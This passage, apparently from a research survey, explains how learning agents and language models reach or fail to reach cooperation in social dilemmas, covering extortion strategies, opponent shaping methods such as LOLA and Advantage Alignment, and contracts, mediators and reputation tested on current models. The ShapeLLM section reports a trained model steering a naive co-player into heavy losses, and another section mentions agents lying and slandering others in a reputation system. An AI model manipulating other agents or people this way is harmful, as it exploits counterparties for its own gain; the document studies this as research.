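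In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can force the other to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce the relation

(extorter's score − P) = χ · (co-player's score − P)

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than one. The relation holds over a long game whatever the co-player does, even if the co-player has a much longer memory.

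Take the payoffs used here, with P = 1, and an extorter that wants twice its co-player's gain over mutual defection. One strategy that achieves this is to cooperate 80 percent of the time after the co-player has cooperated and never after it has defected. If the co-player cooperates in a share q of the rounds, the extorter cooperates in 0.8q of them. The average scores are then:

- extorter: 1 + 2q − 0.8q = 1 + 1.2q
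- co-player: 1 + 2(0.8q) − q = 1 + 0.6q

The extorter's gain is twice the co-player's for any q. The co-player's score rises with q, so its best reply is to cooperate every time. The co-player then earns 1.6 and the extorter earns 2.2, whereas each would earn 2 from mutual cooperation.

Tit-for-tat is the fair version of this strategy, with 80 percent replaced by 100. At about 71 percent, the extorter gains three times as much as the co-player. At 50 percent the co-player gains nothing by cooperating, so the extorter has to stay above that to give it a reason to cooperate.

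Press and Dyson simulated a co-player that changes its strategy in small steps, each of which raises its own score. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 5, all ten runs shown ended at the extorter's best outcome, where the extorter scores 3.94 points and the co-player 1.59. A naive learner is this kind of player because it follows the gradient of its own score, and the extorter's strategy makes that gradient lead to full cooperation.

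A player who suspects that the extorter might back down can refuse to cooperate. Refusing lowers both players' scores, and it makes sense only if the extorter can notice and change. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it.

People sometimes refuse to be extorted. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, found that participants withheld cooperation from extorters, which therefore earned less than generous co-players. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extorters earned more than generous co-players when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Naive learners have no sense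 of fairness that would lead them to refuse, so the simulation by Press and Dyson is the better guide to their behavior.

### What happens when two extorters meet

Two fixed extorters do badly against each other. If each has a factor of 2, each one's gain over mutual defection has to be twice the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so they earn 1 point each. Each cooperates only if the other did in the previous round, and then only 80 percent of the time. Even if both start by cooperating, each has about an 11 percent chance of cooperating ten rounds later.

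Extorters that are still learning can get out of this by acting selfishly at each step. An agent earns more by cooperating with an extorter, even if it is an extorter itself. Suppose one of them begins to cooperate 10 percent of the time after a defection, while the other stays as it is. The first extorter's average rises from 1 point to 1.14. The other's rises to 1.27, so the extortion still works, but both are better off. If the other makes the same change, they average 1.33 each. If both then come to answer every act of cooperation with cooperation, they earn the full 2 points each.

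Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained some agents on episodes that each covered many games, with the co-player updating its policy between games. These learning-aware agents could learn how their moves affected a co-player's later behaviour. They learned to extort naive learners, even when they started from pure defection. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate.

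The process can also fail when an agent forgives too many defections. Its co-player then has no reason to cooperate, because the difference between a and b falls below one half. In experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, naive learners kept that difference large. Agents that trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware players learned to cooperate with other learning-aware agents, while a group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. An agent can find out that its reactions change what others do later only if some players in its group learn between games, as naive learners do. Cooperation therefore depended on these short-sighted players, even though the learning-aware agents extorted them.

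This also explains why LOLA works despite its false assumption. A LOLA agent starts from its co-player's current policy and simulates a few steps of naive learning. After a few steps, the simulated co-player still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, so the agent faces the pressure that turns extortion into cooperation. If the agent simulates many steps, the resemblance weakens and it is in effect learning to extort a naive learner. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents did worse as the number of steps grew. When they trained a new naive learner against a policy that had been trained with 20 steps, the policy forced the learner into unfair cooperation.

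Evolutionary models give similar results. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. When they barred strategies close to extortion, average payoffs fell at every population size they tried, because extorters helped populations get out of mutual defection. Extorters didn't last in large populations, where a mutant that gave in to them earned more than extorters earned from each other. In a population of two, however, selfish strategies won, because all that matters there is doing better than the one rival.

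Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game that involves more than choosing between two moves. Two players collect apples, which grow faster when a nearby river is clean, but cleaning takes time away from harvesting. Each player can also temporarily freeze the other. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other, and froze each other less, than agents trained by earlier methods did. When paired with naive players, learning-aware agents left them most of the cleaning, but the naive players still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by earlier methods.

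### Cooperation from a varied set of opponents

All these methods build the co-player's learning into the training procedure. The experiment by Weis and colleagues, described above as the main exception to naive defection, did not. Their agents played half their 100-round games against other learners and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was a set of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Across ten training runs, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

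The researchers took the process apart to see why:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to work out within a game what it was facing and to switch to the best reply. Its parameters no longer changed during play, but it behaved like a learner inside each game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. On the payoff scale used here, new agents earned about 1.9 or 2.25 points per round, depending on the training method, and the larger figure is above what mutual cooperation pays.
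3. They let two such extorters train against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within single games and then, as training went on, from one game to the next.
4. They combined everything in the mixed training. The fixed strategies forced the agents to keep adapting within each game, which left them open to extortion by each other, and the mutual extortion ended in cooperation.

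So the same agent fills both roles that Meulemans and colleagues had given to separate players. It learns quickly and naively within a game, and slowly learns to shape other agents across games.

This account explains why cooperation collapsed when the researchers told agents who their opponent was or removed the fixed strategies. Agents that were told had nothing to work out, and agents that no longer faced the fixed strategies had no need to adapt to a range of opponents. The first result is a problem for commercial use, since a developer would normally think it helpful to tell an agent who its opponent is.

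The agents' cooperation isn't general goodwill either. Partway through training, they already defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate.

Weis and colleagues argue that the result should also hold for language models, which already adapt within a conversation and learn from very varied data. This extrapolates far beyond their experiment, in which the networks had a single recurrent layer of 128 units, the only game was the two-player prisoner's dilemma, and the random strategies covered every possible way of reacting to the previous round. Developers cannot sample negotiating partners that thoroughly. Also, when two extorters trained against each other with ordinary reinforcement learning, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to defecting.

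### Advantage Alignment in language models

The best results for language models come from Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping cheap enough for models with billions of parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, A¹, the margin by which the agent's return beat the average. Advantage Alignment replaces that number, for the action in round t, with

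A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

The parts are as follows.

- A¹ₜ is what the action does for the agent itself. With β at zero nothing else is left, and the method is naive training.
- A²ₜ is what the action does for the co-player.
- The sum adds up how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, and γ gives recent rounds more weight. It is positive if things have gone well for the agent and negative if they have gone badly.
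- β sets the strength of the whole addition.

The added term rewards actions that help the co-player if the agent has done well so far, and actions that hurt the co-player if it has done badly. This leads to tit-for-tat, although nobody programmed that strategy into the rule. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the co-player, with the values that Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the two previous rounds, the sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the total for cooperating is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.71, or about +0.54, so training makes cooperation more likely after such a history. If the agent's advantage was −1 in both rounds, the total is about −2.54, and training strongly discourages cooperation.

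The formula follows from the assumption that the co-player chooses an action more often the more it expects to earn from it. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that LOLA relies on the same product of advantages. It also proves that the addition preserves Nash equilibria. Always defecting is one of these equilibria in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the method can lead agents away from defection during training but does not guarantee that it will.

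Piche and colleagues used the method on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same three games in which naive training had produced greed. Half the opponents were earlier versions of the agent, which had not been enough to prevent greed in naive training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with a co-player that always cooperates. Against one that always defects they lost the first round and then defected as well. The average points per round in the other two games, over eight training runs, were:

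| Co-player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another Advantage Alignment agent | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| A cooperator | 134.0, co-player 102.7 | 44.9, co-player 37.1 |
| A greedy agent | 82.0, co-player 86.5 | 26.2, co-player 30.0 |
| For comparison: two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The results against greedy co-players matter most for a firm that has to deal with strangers. An Advantage Alignment agent earns almost as much against a greedy agent as it would by being greedy itself. The unconditional cooperators fell to 68.3 and 17.5 points against the same kind of opponent. However, the Advantage Alignment agents took more than their share from cooperators, which never retaliated.

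A harder test is to face an opponent trained specifically to beat the agent, as the small Qwen model was against GPT-OSS-120B. Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split and trained naive learners against them. The learners found no way to exploit the frozen agents and learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned the highest reward. So naive training can produce a cooperator rather than a defector when the co-player reciprocates, as the inequality for the repeated game predicts.

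Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

The method mostly works very well or not at all, which the averages don't show. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended at the greedy level of about 27.5, so the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. The failed runs eventually produced text that ignored the required format. Training an Olmo model of the same size with the settings chosen for Qwen failed in all three runs, with malformed output after roughly 400 steps. A large β also caused problems. The added term is a product, so it is positive when both factors are negative, and agents could increase it by doing badly while their co-player also did badly. These look like engineering problems that more tuning could reduce, but the method has not yet been shown to work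 outside the Qwen family.

Another difficulty is that the formula doesn't single out a free-rider in a larger group. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for any number of agents, which adds up the advantages of all the others and multiplies the sum by the agent's own record. That record doesn't show who caused a loss, so if one of ten parties free-rides, the formula leads the agent to act against all nine others about equally. In two-player tit-for-tat, by contrast, retaliation always falls on the player who defected. Piche and colleagues tested only pairs of agents.

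### Whether rivals would have to share their rewards

The formula contains A², the co-player's advantage, which can't be computed without the co-player's rewards. Rewards are sensitive information between rival firms, because a buyer that reveals what a shipment is worth to it tells the seller how high the price can go. Many firms would refuse to train their agents together on true valuations.

Firms may not need access to each other's rewards to train agents this way. In the experiments by Piche and colleagues, the co-players were copies and earlier versions of the same agent, so one developer had all the rewards. After training, the agent acts only on what it can observe. A firm could therefore train its agent alone, against simulated partners whose rewards it makes up, before deploying it with real ones. But this training may be unrealistic, because the agent learns to reciprocate with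 partners like itself, while real partners may value other things and signal cooperation differently. A later section covers the evidence on how models behave with unfamiliar partners.

Weis and colleagues avoid the issue altogether because their agents train only on their own rewards. The agents instead need a wide range of opponents that react in different ways.

### Shaping a co-player into losing

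The techniques that lead to cooperation also work for exploitation. Garcia Segura and colleagues built a method called ShapeLLM and tested it with two copies of the small Gemma model from their naive-training experiment. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five games, and its prompt contained a running count of the outcomes of all earlier rounds. Its training therefore reinforced moves that increased its later rewards by influencing what the naive learner learned.

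In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4. The shaper scored 3.96 and its co-player 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. It did about as well against co-players that started out cooperating 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time.

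This is worse than extortion as Press and Dyson defined it. A fixed extorter has to leave its co-player more than 1 point, since the co-player could otherwise do better by defecting. In this game, that limits the extorter to about 3.67 points. The shaper exceeded this limit because its co-player kept cooperating long after it should have stopped. This was probably due to the shrinking gradient described in the previous section, which makes a learner that almost always cooperates slow to change. With more training, the co-player might have recovered.

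A selfish shaper can lead a naive co-player to a good outcome when that outcome is also best for the shaper. In a stag hunt, where hunting stag together pays both players the most, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hares, and the average score was 1.30 points. When one player was a shaper, both earned 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation paid the shaper 6 points instead of 3 and the co-player's payoffs were unchanged, both players cooperated in every run.

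That weakens the hopeful reading of the LOLA results. Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA scored 1.96 points against another LOLA agent and 1.72 against a naive learner, so a developer using it had reason to want others to adopt it. A shaper like the one in ShapeLLM earns 3.96 points against a naive co-player but only 3 with a fully cooperative partner. A firm with such an agent would rather deal with naive learners and has no reason to help them improve.

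Nobody has shown that this kind of shaping works on a large model that reasons before it acts. A firm can also block it by not training its agent on the agent's dealings with outsiders. The agent could still adapt within a conversation, which developers want it to do, and the extorters in the experiment by Weis and colleagues needed only that kind of adaptation.

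## The view that cooperation depends on enforceable rules

Opponent shaping works only if developers choose to use it, and a firm with a profitable greedy agent has little reason to. Some researchers would therefore leave the agents as they are and change the rules of the game. Under the right rules, a selfish agent earns more by cooperating, so it no longer matters whether its developer wanted it to cooperate. More capable agents should even help, since they would recognize sooner that cooperating is in their interest.

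Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare four such changes in *CoopEval*, which they call cooperation mechanisms. They define a mechanism as a change that leaves every player free to act as before and adds no points from outside. Several familiar arrangements don't solve the dilemma. If players promise each other to cooperate, each still earns one point more by defecting. If A commits to cooperating first, B can still get 3 points by defecting.

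### Four mechanisms on the standard payoffs

Repetition works through the threat of losing future cooperation. As in the earlier calculation, a player who defects against grim trigger gains one point now and loses one in every round still to come. If there is a chance δ of another round after each one, the expected number of further rounds is

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

which equals one when δ is 1/2. So if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, defecting doesn't pay. At 80 percent, the players can expect four more rounds, and a defector gives up four points to gain one. The players must not know which round is the last. If they know it is the tenth, nobody can punish a defection there, so both defect in it. Then nothing they do in the ninth round affects the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and so on back to the start.

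Reputation extends the threat to players who meet only once, because each player's next partners see a record of its behaviour. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a donation game in which a donor can give up c points to give a recipient b points, and no pair meets twice. They show that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the weight on the next round is at least c/b. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player who cooperates loses one point and the other player gains two, so the threshold is again 1/2.

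The record has to contain enough information, though. If A defects against a known exploiter and the record lists only A's own moves, A's next partner can't tell that defection from exploitation. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, explain that scoring players only on their own moves is therefore unstable, since refusing to help a defector damages a player's own reputation. A better rule is that players lose their good standing only by defecting against someone in good standing. To apply it, a player has to know what a partner's earlier partners had done, and what their partners had done before that.

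A mediator is a third party to which players can hand over their choice. It announces its plan in advance: cooperate if both players delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A's points are then:

| | B delegates | B cooperates on its own | B defects on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A cooperates on its own | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A defects on its own | 1 | 3 | 1 |

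Delegating never earns A less than defecting, and it earns A one point more if B also delegates. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. The mediator works even if the game is played only once and there is no record of past behavior.

Contracts change the payoffs themselves. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other t points. If both defect, the payments cancel. Against a cooperator, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. Against a defector, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if t is more than 1. With t at 1.5, the game becomes:

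| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 1.5, B gets 1.5 |
| A defects | A gets 1.5, B gets 1.5 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses this example, with three points subtracted from every payoff. Selfish players have a reason to sign the contract, because each can expect 2 points with it and 1 without it.

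The contract also repairs the gradient that turned naive learners into defectors. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected points are now

1 + 2q − p + t(p − q)

and their slope with respect to p is t − 1 instead of −1. At 1.5 the slope is +0.5, so the ordinary training that used to make A defect makes it cooperate. Christoffersen and colleagues found this in practice with two, four and eight reinforcement learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners that could sign contracts reached the highest possible total. Learners without contracts did not, and neither did learners that could make each other gifts of reward, since a selfish agent has no reason to give anything away once the round is over.

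Contracts can also help when one side gains nothing from cooperation itself. In Christoffersen and colleagues' traffic game, an ambulance loses 100 points for every step of delay, while the cars in front of it lose 1. The cars would only lose by letting it through, and the two sides are not equals who could promise each other future favours. The learners did much better when the ambulance could give the cars points to wait.

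Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a single-round game has an outcome that every player prefers to one of the game's equilibria, each of the four mechanisms can support that outcome as an equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this requires that another round be likely enough. The threats that support the better outcome are also credible, meaning that players would still want to carry them out when the time came.

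### Six models in four dilemmas

A theorem about rational players doesn't show that language models will find these equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 in four games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs used here.
- In the public goods game, three players each decided whether to contribute, and the multiplier was 1.5.
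- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Two sellers at 5 earn 5 each, but one of them could earn 6 by asking 4, and the same logic leads all the way down to 2.
- In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest more in the other's business while the other decides whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing earns each of them 10, and doing neither earns each 4.

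The prompts labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, told each model to maximise its own total points, and did not name the games. The models answered with a probability for each action. Every combination of models played three times, except under reputation, where partners changed from round to round. Each model made 8,586 decisions, for a total of more than 50,000.

In the tests of repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 80 percent and the models saw the previous three rounds. In theory, that is enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a defector gains 1 point but loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points even if the punishment lasts only three rounds. One version of the reputation test showed only the partner's own past games, and the other also showed the histories of the partner's earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, each model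 proposed a design and the players voted on all of them. A contract took effect only if everyone signed the winning design, and delegating to the mediator was always optional.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The figures for single games are calculated from the points that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
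| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models defected almost every time, including Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80 percent of the time. Cooperating lowered its average score to −0.13 on the scale, less than it would have scored if everyone had defected. Since the models were told to get the most points, defecting was the right answer in a single round. The baseline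 is therefore weak evidence about agents with vaguer instructions.

As this view predicts, the same models with the same selfish instruction cooperated far more once the rules changed. Their written reasoning also fits the view. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort that reasoning into 15 kinds of justification, and the most common under the mechanisms were maximising one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium. Concern for the group's total payoff was rare.

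Contracts had their largest advantage in the public goods game. This is probably because, under repetition, a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider also hurts the third player, while a contract charges only the free rider. Also, since the players vote on the proposed contracts, only one needs to be well designed. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least weakly dominant. The trust game was harder, and only half to two thirds of most models' proposals made cooperating at least weakly dominant.

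Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen, often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the dominant strategy but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". But in a stag hunt that the researchers added as a check, contracts were the only mechanism under which GPT-4o and Qwen could not reliably coordinate on the better outcome.

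Some models can also lose out when the average payoff is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if every model had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude ended with 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, although this score varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to models that occasionally defected. Presumably it also paid those models under the contracts it had signed.

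### What happens when successful models spread

In a real market, customers would drop a model that keeps losing money. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which strategies that earn more become more common. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each step, a model's share changes by the rule

new share = old share × e^(0.1 × payoff) ÷ the sum of the same product over all models

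where the payoff is what the model earns on average against the current population. If one model earns a point more than another, its share grows about 10.5 percent faster per step, so the ratio between their shares grows tenfold in 23 steps. The simulation ran for 1,000 steps. The models themselves don't change, only how common each one is.

| Mechanism | Average payoff before selection | After selection |
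| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection drives out GPT-4o, the one model that sometimes cooperates, and everyone's payoff falls. With a mechanism, selection instead works against models that exploit others, because they do well only while the models they exploit are common. As those models disappear, the exploiters are left facing models that retaliate or that sign contracts the exploiters handle badly. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end.

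The effect was largest under repetition, where the initial average hid big differences between models. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which reduced cooperation for the rest of the match. Once these models had become rare, the average score in the traveller's dilemma rose from 3.08 points to the maximum of 5. This is perhaps the most encouraging result in the study, because repetition needs no contract or third party.

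However, the simulation only selects among six existing models. It doesn't include new models trained to beat the ones that survive, and Tewolde and colleagues leave agents built or fine-tuned for these games to future work. They couldn't run the simulation for reputation, because partners changed every round and there is no table of results for fixed match-ups.

### Why reputation did so badly

In theory, reputation can support the same outcomes as the other mechanisms, but in the experiment it recovered less than a third of the possible gain. One reason is that the records were bad from the start. In the first round, when nobody had a history yet, all models except the two Geminis free-rode or undercut 50 to 100 percent of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

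A more serious problem was that the models did not reward good behaviour. They punished bad behaviour, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent among such partners has no selfish reason to build a good reputation. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58 percent of their reasoning and never mentioned reciprocity.

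The models may also have struggled to read the records. They did worse with the fuller version, which theory favours but which listed games nested several levels deep. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the history in that version from three rounds to two raised the average score from 1.36 points to 1.54. But lowering the chance of another round from 80 to 70 percent also raised it, to 1.47, although the theory predicts less cooperation when the future matters less. Either the models weren't weighing the future as the theory assumes, or these differences are partly noise from a small number of repeats.

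Cooperation is harder to sustain in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that all stable rules for sustaining group cooperation through reputation follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". One member with a bad reputation is then enough to stop everyone from contributing. Cooperation can also depend on how many players start with a good reputation, with a tipping point between full cooperation and collapse. This fits the public goods game, where many models defected at once and the reputation scores were only 0.10 and 0.17. The same paper finds that current language models are too forgiving when they judge reputations, whereas the players in CoopEval seem too harsh. Both can be true, because a model that judges leniently may still defect when its own points are at stake.

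Zhu and colleagues got much more cooperation by letting agents talk about each other. In their donation game, the recipient posts a public message about the donor after every round, in one of five tones, and later donors can read all the messages. The agents are instructed to act selfishly, as in CoopEval. Without the messages, none of the four reasoning models tested ever donated. With them, the eight models in the study cooperated between 60 and 100 percent of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 0 to 98 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning went from 0 to 100. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models went back to defecting most of the time, as the theory predicts.

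The messages seem to have given the agents a shared understanding of what the record meant. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a 1 or 0 without telling the agents which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Telling them helped, but several models still cooperated less than with full messages. The system also worked despite some lying. With most models, two attackers who always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else earned less than the ordinary agents. But the setting was easier than CoopEval in other ways. Future rewards counted for almost as much as present ones, with a weight of 0.99, and each group apparently ran on a single model, so its members were likely to interpret messages the same way.

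CoopEval also left out partner choice, one of the main benefits of a good reputation, because its program assigned partners at random. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe an earlier experiment in which simple learners failed to cooperate even with a central reputation system, and another in which learners that could choose partners by their records did learn to cooperate. Losing customers over bad reviews gives a shop a stronger incentive to behave well than occasional retaliation from strangers who have to deal with it anyway. The CoopEval scores therefore probably understate how much reputation could help cooperation in an open market.

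### Why defection remains an equilibrium

The theorem by Tewolde and colleagues guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If B is going to defect rather than delegate to the mediator, A gets 1 point whether or not it delegates. If B is going to refuse the contract, A's signature has no effect. Under repetition and reputation, a player whose opponents always defect does best to defect too. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other.

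The risk of cooperating alone varies between mechanisms. An agent loses nothing by delegating to a mediator or signing a contract, even if the other side doesn't, so it needs only a slight hope that the other will join in. Under repetition, an agent that cooperates alone in the first round loses a point, and under reputation it can lose one with every new partner. The order of the CoopEval results matches this difference in risk.

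Christoffersen and colleagues prove a stronger result for contracts under special conditions. If one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the range of possible contracts is wide enough, and the agents see everything relevant, then every equilibrium with credible threats gives the group its highest possible total. For example, suppose there are two players, A makes the offer, and B gets 1 point if it refuses. B accepts any offer that leaves it with a little more than 1 point, and A keeps the rest, so A offers the contract that produces the largest total.

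However, A can keep most of the points. In the prisoner's dilemma the largest total is 4 points. A can demand that B pay it nearly 1 point for signing, after which both cooperate, and A ends with almost 3 points and B with little more than 1. That is worse for B than the extortion worked out in the previous section, which left the co-player with 1.6. A designer can limit the payments a contract may contain, but in some games this also rules out the contracts that would produce the most for the group. If both sides can make proposals, the guarantee fails, because an agent can use its own proposal to improve what it would get by rejecting the other's.

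### What enforcement has to supply

In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, a signed contract changes the agents' rewards directly, so there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". In CoopEval, the program that ran the games made the payments. Real agents and their principals can refuse to pay, so contracts need an enforcer with the power to collect. Mediators instead need players to trust that they will follow their announced plans. A later section discusses who would run mediators or enforce contracts, and whether agents could do without a mediator by reading each other's code.

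Imperfect enforcement can be enough. If a defector's payment t is enforced with probability e, the defector expects to pay e·t, and cooperating is dominant when e·t is more than 1. A payment of 1.5 points is enough if enforcement succeeds more than two thirds of the time, and a payment of 10 points is enough if it succeeds more than one time in ten. But large penalties deter only agents whose principals can pay them. They also mean that an innocent agent loses more if it is penalized by mistake, and an agent that foresees this may refuse to sign.

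The enforcer also has to know who defected. Christoffersen and colleagues explicitly require this for their simpler contracts, which depend only on the state of the world. Each agent's deviation must leave a trace that distinguishes it from any other agent's. The crawlers that overloaded SourceHut would not meet this condition. They passed as ordinary visitors, so nobody enforcing a fine for overloading would have known whom to charge.

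Agents might also punish each other without a central enforcer. This creates a second dilemma, because punishing usually has some downside for the punisher but benefits everyone, so each agent would prefer others to do it. Game theorists call those who leave it to others second-order free riders. Agents may also punish cooperators, for example to make a rival look bad when they are competing to be chosen as partners.

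Dasgupta and Musolesi simulated learners with several combinations of punishment, reputation and partner choice. Agents cooperated more when they could punish their own partners, especially if they could also see reputations and choose partners. Adding third-party punishment produced the most cooperation in the fewest games. But punishment takes points from both sides, so the most cooperative population isn't necessarily the best off. The populations that punished only their own partners earned significantly more overall.

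There is little evidence on punishment among language models. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had eight agents split restaurant bills, which tempts each one to order the expensive meal. Cooperation spread when some agents scolded those who ordered it. However, the prompts assigned the strategies, such as always cooperating and punishing defectors, and a formula determined when an agent copied a more successful agent's strategy. The experiment mostly shows that models can follow such strategies when told to, so it can't establish that selfish agents would choose to punish others when doing so lowers their own payoff.

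### A planner that learns which incentives to pay

An early version of this idea relied entirely on one outside agent. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planner to games between naive learners. After each round, the planner sees what the players did and can raise or lower each player's reward by up to 3 points, without the players signing any agreement. In most of the experiments the planner can also create points, which the definition by Tewolde and colleagues would not allow.

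The planner wants the players' original payoffs to add up to as much as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't help it much, because its payments are not part of that sum. They matter only through their effect on what the players learn. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead, an idea that Baumann and colleagues took from LOLA. It adjusts its own parameters, θₚ, in the direction

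Σᵢ ηᵢ · (∂²Vᵢᵖ/∂θₚ∂θᵢ) · (∂V/∂θᵢ)

where θᵢ is player i's parameter, ηᵢ is the size of its learning steps, Vᵢᵖ is what it expects to receive from the planner, and V is the sum of the original payoffs. The middle factor measures how a change in the payments would change what player i learns. The last factor measures how much that would help the group.

In the prisoner's dilemma they used, as in the one here, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so a bonus of more than one point for cooperating reverses the incentive. After 4,000 rounds, the probability that both players cooperated was 0.004 percent without the planner and 98.7 percent with it.

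The planner's payments also eventually shrank towards zero. At first it rewarded cooperation, which required few payments while cooperation was rare. Once the players cooperated most of the time, it switched to punishing defection, which had become rare by then. A credible penalty requires almost no payments when hardly anyone incurs it, and the same is true of a contract that everyone keeps.

When Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the players continue for another 4,000 rounds, the probability of mutual cooperation fell to 0.48 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. It stayed at 99.6 percent in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without a planner. So a temporary planner can move agents from a bad equilibrium to a good one, but in a prisoner's dilemma the incentives have to stay in place.

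Two restrictions weakened the results. When the planner could only move points from one player to the other, as a contract does, the probability of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 91.4 percent. When it had to estimate the effects of its payments from the games it observed, as any real planner would, the probability fell to 61.3 percent and the average payment rose from 0.77 to 3.31 points per round.

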